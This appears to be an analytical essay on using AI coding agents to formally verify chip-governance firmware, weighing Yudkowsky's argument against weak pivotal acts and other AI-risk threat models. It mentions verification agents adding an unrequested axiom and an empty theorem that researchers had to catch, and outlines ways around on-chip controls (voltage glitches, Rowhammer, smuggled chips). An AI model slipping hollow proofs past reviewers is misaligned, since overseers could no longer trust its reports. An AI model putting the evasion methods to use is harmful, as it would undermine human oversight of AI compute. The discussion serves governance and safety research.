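New firmware can run on chips that owners already have, so it doesn't require making new ones. If agents could speed up 90 per cent of a firmware project tenfold, the whole project would go 5.3 times faster. Even if they did that 90 per cent instantly, it would go only 10 times faster. The remaining work would include tests on real chips, outside review and the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne give 2 to 4 years for a firmware update, but that covers a full flexHEG system with its rules about AI workloads, so a simple licence check should take less time.

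Later updates can also spread quickly if new licences work only on chips with recent firmware. With three-month licences, an owner could delay an update by at most three months. Shorter licences would reduce that delay but give operators more work.

Getting the first version onto the chips is harder. Existing firmware doesn't require a licence, so an owner who never installs the update can keep using the chips as before. States that had agreed to a scheme could have inspectors watch the installation. But a smuggler wouldn't install the update, so it is a poor remedy for chips that have already disappeared.

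Firmware also inherits any weaknesses in the hardware it runs on, including vulnerability to voltage glitches during secure boot. Petrie and Aarne think software that relies on a chip's existing protections, though similarly limited in security, may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. For use between rival states, they would add tamper evidence, other sensors and intelligence work until better hardware is ready. Seals and cameras could be in place within one to three years, well before governed chips make up most of the world's supply.

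## How capable and autonomous the AI must be

Nearly all the results so far came from AI models that companies already sell. Some people doubt that such models can do much about the danger from far more powerful AI, because they think any AI able to end that danger must itself be dangerously capable and able to pursue goals on its own. Securing governance chips is a proposed counterexample. AI could do much of the engineering by writing proofs and looking for flaws, and states could then use the chips to limit the training of dangerous models.

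### The argument against weak pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument in 2022. He calls an act pivotal if it stops everyone else from building an AI that would kill humanity. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act needs. A weak pivotal act would achieve the same end with an AI too limited to be dangerous. He argues that none exists:

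1. A careful developer can't remove the danger by building only weak AI, because other developers will build stronger AI later.
2. Somebody therefore has to stop the others.
3. People can't do this now, because their opponents are about as capable as they are.
4. An AI that changes this must do things that people could not work out how to do themselves.
5. An AI with that much ability is not safe by virtue of being weak.

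"There are no pivotal weak acts," he concluded, in a passage that Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because an AI can also change what is possible by making familiar work cheap. People knew how to verify an operating-system kernel long before agents could help, but it took years of expert labour and few organisations paid for it. However, Yudkowsky's claim is about acts that have to wait for AI. If people could secure governance chips without AI, given enough money, he could reasonably ask why they haven't done it. The counterexample therefore has to be limited to AI making the chips available sooner and at lower cost.

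Yudkowsky's later version of the example is closer to on-chip governance. According to *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, he replaced burning GPUs with subtly changing all of them so that nobody could use them to create a human-level AI. A licence block might have a similar effect, but manufacturers would fit it openly to new chips, under laws or treaties. An AI that altered every existing chip would have to be far more powerful than one that helps to check a circuit.

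### Replies from security and politics

Critch agrees that it would be unsafe for one laboratory or one AI to attempt a pivotal act. If a laboratory planned to destroy its rivals' chips, the rivals would be frightened into racing to act first. But he thinks many institutions could achieve the same outcome in stages, each doing a part. His example is an internet with much better security and a network of devices that can shut down computers running rogue AI. On-chip governance fits this pattern well because chip makers, governments and inspectors would have separate jobs.

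In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether "way more secure" meant that AIs with superhuman security skills would have to rewrite every system, accounting even for hardware flaws such as Rowhammer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of cells in a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows, which can let it change data it has no permission to write.

Another commenter replied that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack. Such a system has fixed code, runs no outside programs, accepts very few kinds of input and uses several computers that compare their results. Rowhammer attackers usually need to run their own code on the target for minutes or days, which this system does not allow.

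A licence block built into silicon is close to this description, since it has one narrow job and doesn't run the owner's programs. Licence firmware on an existing accelerator is less protected, because the owner runs programs on the same chip and may be able to disturb memory the firmware uses. The commenter was also thinking mainly of remote attackers, not of an owner with the chip in a laboratory.

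A third participant objected that a system for detecting rogue AI could not be so simple, because it would have to process large amounts of complicated data and its software would need constant updates. Engineers can make a noughts-and-crosses program that nobody can hack without physical access, but a general monitor is much harder to secure. The same trade-off applies to governance chips. A block that counts operations is small enough to prove correct, but the count doesn't show whether those operations are training a model to design weapons or to forecast weather. Engineers would have to secure far more code in a guarantee processor designed to distinguish the two.

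### Building the mechanism and ending the risk

A secure chip would give governments a way to enforce a limit. Even with AI that writes better proofs, governments would still have to agree on the limit, apply it to every important chip maker, deal with older chips and refuse licences for dangerous work.

*Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), a newsletter, summarizes a report from MIRI's treaty team. The report proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, verify how they are used, and ban some kinds of AI research. The team thinks that this would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it at once, but that the political will does not yet exist. If the team is right, the obstacle is a lack of political agreement, which a more capable AI engineer would not fix.

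The treaty team also warns that new development methods could weaken the agreement. Suppose the computation needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 3,700, which is below the 10,000 chips whose unauthorised use Petrie's licence scheme aims to prevent. The scheme would then fail even if the chips worked as designed, unless states kept lowering the limit and could detect smaller clusters.

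Yudkowsky's argument therefore still largely holds as a warning against expecting a technical device to end the risk. But it doesn't show that building the device requires dangerous AI, because that depends on the engineering work involved.

### Three levels of autonomy

"More autonomous AI" can mean several things, so it helps to distinguish three ways of using a model:

- **An assistant** answers requests. An engineer asks for an assertion about the licence counter, reads the answer, runs the model checker and decides what to ask next.
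- **A coding agent** works for hours under a checker. A person has chosen the goal, and the checker decides whether the result is acceptable.
- **A research system** sets the plan itself. It decides which attacks matter, what to specify, which experiments to run and when to abandon an approach.

Today's commercial assistants already include coding agents. Claude Code, which wrote the xv6 and Iris proofs, is available by subscription.

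Capability and autonomy are separate. A very capable model can have a narrow job, such as returning a proof that a small program checks on another computer. A weaker model with access to the internet, signing keys and the chip's source code might do more harm. The checker limits the damage from a bad proof but doesn't restrain the model that produced it, so engineers still have to isolate the model.

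### What people contributed

Published studies differ in how much they left to the agents. The table compares four of them.

| Study | Who chose the architecture | Who wrote the specification | How long agents worked alone | What people had to catch or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Xv6's developers designed the kernel; the researchers designed the proof | Researchers set the goals; agents drafted most function specifications | About 21 minutes per typed prompt on average, but sometimes days | An added axiom, an empty theorem about power failures and plans that led nowhere |
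| Ada/SPARK software (Philipp) | The agent offered alternatives and the supervisor chose | The agent, mostly from published standards; a person reviewed it | Several modules in largely unattended runs | Hidden assumptions and code left out of the proof |
| Iris lemmas (Kan and colleagues) | The library's developers | The library's developers | Up to 4.7 hours on one lemma | Possible copying of the published proofs |
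| AutoSOUP memory checks (Amusuo and colleagues) | A conventional program directed each step | Standard rules for safe memory access | A little over two hours per harness | Whether a flaw mattered for security |

The xv6 average comes from dividing 2,153 hours of agent time by 6,058 typed prompts. Agent time per prompt varied widely, because agents sometimes worked in parallel and some sessions continued automatically. The prompts came to about 160,000 words, roughly three times the length of the paper. Most were short, and the long ones were mainly used to tell an agent which abstraction to use or to reject one it had proposed.

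These long prompts mattered because agents could work for days without getting closer to a proof. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked one to prove that the kernel could safely run any user's program, it began listing every instruction and memory state such a program might have. Another agent, asked to record which processor core was running each piece of code, started rewriting every specification in the project. The researchers concluded that they had not understood these problems well enough when they assigned them. They stopped the agents, discarded the work and wrote more precise goals. Three of the hardest jobs took three attempts each.

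Agents can supply some of this direction themselves. One agent spent about two days revising a plan for the kernel's disk cache without success, even after the researchers told it to step back. The researchers then asked a second agent to study the failed plans and a third to review the new plan. The three agents exchanged a design document about ten times in a few hours, after which the first agent finished the proofs in about two hours. People still noticed that the work had stalled and chose the remedy, but software could perhaps do that too.

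The Ada/SPARK supervisor wrote no code or proofs and never prescribed a particular edit. The agents maintained their own instructions, adding what they had learned after each project. Philipp saw no change in quality when he switched from one company's model to another's, mainly to save money. This suggests that the prover's feedback mattered more than the choice between two strong models, but it doesn't show that a much weaker model would have done as well.

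Philipp also gave an agent a few hours to prove P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. He soon abandoned the attempt. A proof assistant could have checked a finished proof, but the agent had no way to measure whether it was getting closer to one. An agent verifying licence firmware is much easier to direct because each function it proves correct is visible progress.

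These studies needed coding agents and experienced people, but no research system. That is good evidence about software with a clear specification, but weaker evidence about a project whose supervisors don't know what a good specification would look like.

### Jobs that might need stronger AI

Specifying a whole system is the hardest remaining software job. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* calls this the elicitation problem, in which people have to work out what they want and check that the formal statement matches it. In a discussion of *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?*, one commenter who supports formal methods thinks "unhackable" oversells them, because a large system keeps changing and engineers would have to specify the right behaviour of every complicated part.

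Existing agents can draft the few pages of licence-block rules that people need to read. A more capable model might usefully notice an event that everyone else had overlooked, but it couldn't decide for two rival states how long a licence should last or when an authoriser may refuse one. Either state's experts would also find it harder to trust a specification too subtle for them to understand.

There is a better case for using stronger AI to develop rules about AI workloads, because nobody has yet found one that owners can't evade. Finding such a rule takes research, and agents can't prove code correct until someone knows what the code should do. An AI that can do research might help, although people could also choose a simpler rule, such as licensing all computation above a fixed amount.

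New tamper-resistant materials pose a different problem because engineers have to build samples and attack them. Suppose that takes 12 rounds of one month each. An AI that did all the design work instantly would save only the design time, while one that chose better experiments and needed only four rounds would save eight months. Greater scientific ability could therefore help a lot, but the AI would still need laboratory results and people or machines to make the samples. It might not need to work unsupervised.

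Unknown physical attacks are the strongest reason to want better AI. A proof covers only the effects in its model, a limit that the same newsletter calls the world-spec gap. Before researchers discovered Rowhammer, a proof about memory would normally have assumed that reading one row did not change the data in neighbouring rows.

Current agents can explore variations on a known physical effect, but discovering a new one would be much harder. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues had agents attack seven defences, with full, partial or no knowledge of how each worked. The agents looked for patterns of memory access that flipped bits or made the memory controller stall. The researchers argue that chip makers can no longer count on secrecy to protect these defences. But the seven defences were deliberately made too weak, and the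 agents already knew what kind of attack to look for.

The attacker's AI will improve as well. A correct proof that no message can open the gate still holds against a much more intelligent attacker, because no such message exists. The attacker could succeed only by exploiting something the proof doesn't cover, such as an unmodelled voltage effect. Defenders can therefore use today's agents to rule out the attacks a proof covers, but they may need steadily better agents to look for other attacks for as long as the chips remain in use.

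### How fast autonomy is growing

The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

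By this measure, an unaided agent is still far from being able to complete a project like seL4. The kernel proof took 11 person-years, or about 20,000 hours at 1,800 hours a year. That is around 740 times the current horizon, so reaching it would take nine or ten more doublings, which is almost three years at the recent rate and about five and a half at the older rate. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long. Even then, a system that succeeded only half the time would still need supervision.

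Agents verified xv6 without any of this because people and a proof assistant divided the project into smaller jobs. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of proving a function on each independent attempt. In seven attempts, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of proving the function, and the checker identifies the proof that works. Without a checker, ten jobs in a row would all succeed only about once in a thousand tries, and nobody would know which results to trust. Real attempts are less independent, since an agent may repeat a mistake, but a checker still makes failures much easier to recover from.

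*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how agents performed in OpenAI's own research. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of their tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent's success on one part of a chip project may therefore be weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

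Both sets of figures suggest that people will soon be able to delegate longer tasks to AI agents. They are weaker evidence about research systems, because people chose the tasks, and an agent that can complete a week-long proof may still be unable to judge whether the theorem is worth proving.

### Whether better AI is what the work needs

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay written before the xv6 proof, argues that more advanced AI would remove many of the obstacles to formal verification, but not all. It assumes that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. Taking the often-quoted total of 20 person-years for seL4's 10,000 lines, a program of n lines would need:

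effort = 20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

A guarantee processor with 20,000 lines of firmware would then need 80 person-years without AI, or eight if AI made the work ten times faster. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would need 320 million person-years, so verifying it would be impractical even if AI made the work a thousand times faster. Whether verification needs much stronger AI depends heavily on the amount of code.

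The essay's most plausible estimate was a gain of three to ten times over the next few years. Its formula implies that xv6's 6,657 lines would have taken nearly nine person-years without AI. The project took about seven person-months, roughly a fifteenth of that. The two theorems are too different for an exact comparison, but the estimate now looks cautious for small systems. The essay also expressed doubt about how much AI would help with programs that run on several processor cores at once. Agents have since verified xv6, which is such a program, although people still had to plan how its functions share data.

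Its other reasons for doubt have held up better. People still need to know what they want the software to do, and they may not adopt verified code once it exists. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but far more developers use the unverified OpenSSL. Developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. A governance scheme avoids part of this problem because a chip maker can install the verified firmware itself, but it must first want to or be required to.

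IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal in which AI is not the bottleneck. IFP calls for a three-year public research programme, costing about $30 million, to build a working prototype of a guarantee processor and enclosure, which industry would then develop into a product. It lists the programme's ingredients as funding, talent and speed, and says no existing company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to do the work in time.

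At $300,000 per person-year, that budget would pay for 100 person-years, slightly more than the 40 to 90 in Petrie and Aarne's estimates. The two figures are not independent, because the proposal's author also worked on the flexHEG reports. But even if the true cost were several times higher, a government that considered the chips important could afford the work without help from AI.

Agents could help more with talent and speed. A project may struggle to hire proof experts at any price, and agents let a small team do the work of a much larger one. They could also finish the design in time for an earlier generation of chips. Coding agents can already provide these substantial benefits. But a chip maker that sells every accelerator it can produce has little commercial reason to add a circuit that can switch them off, so the incentive has to come from buyers, regulators and treaties.
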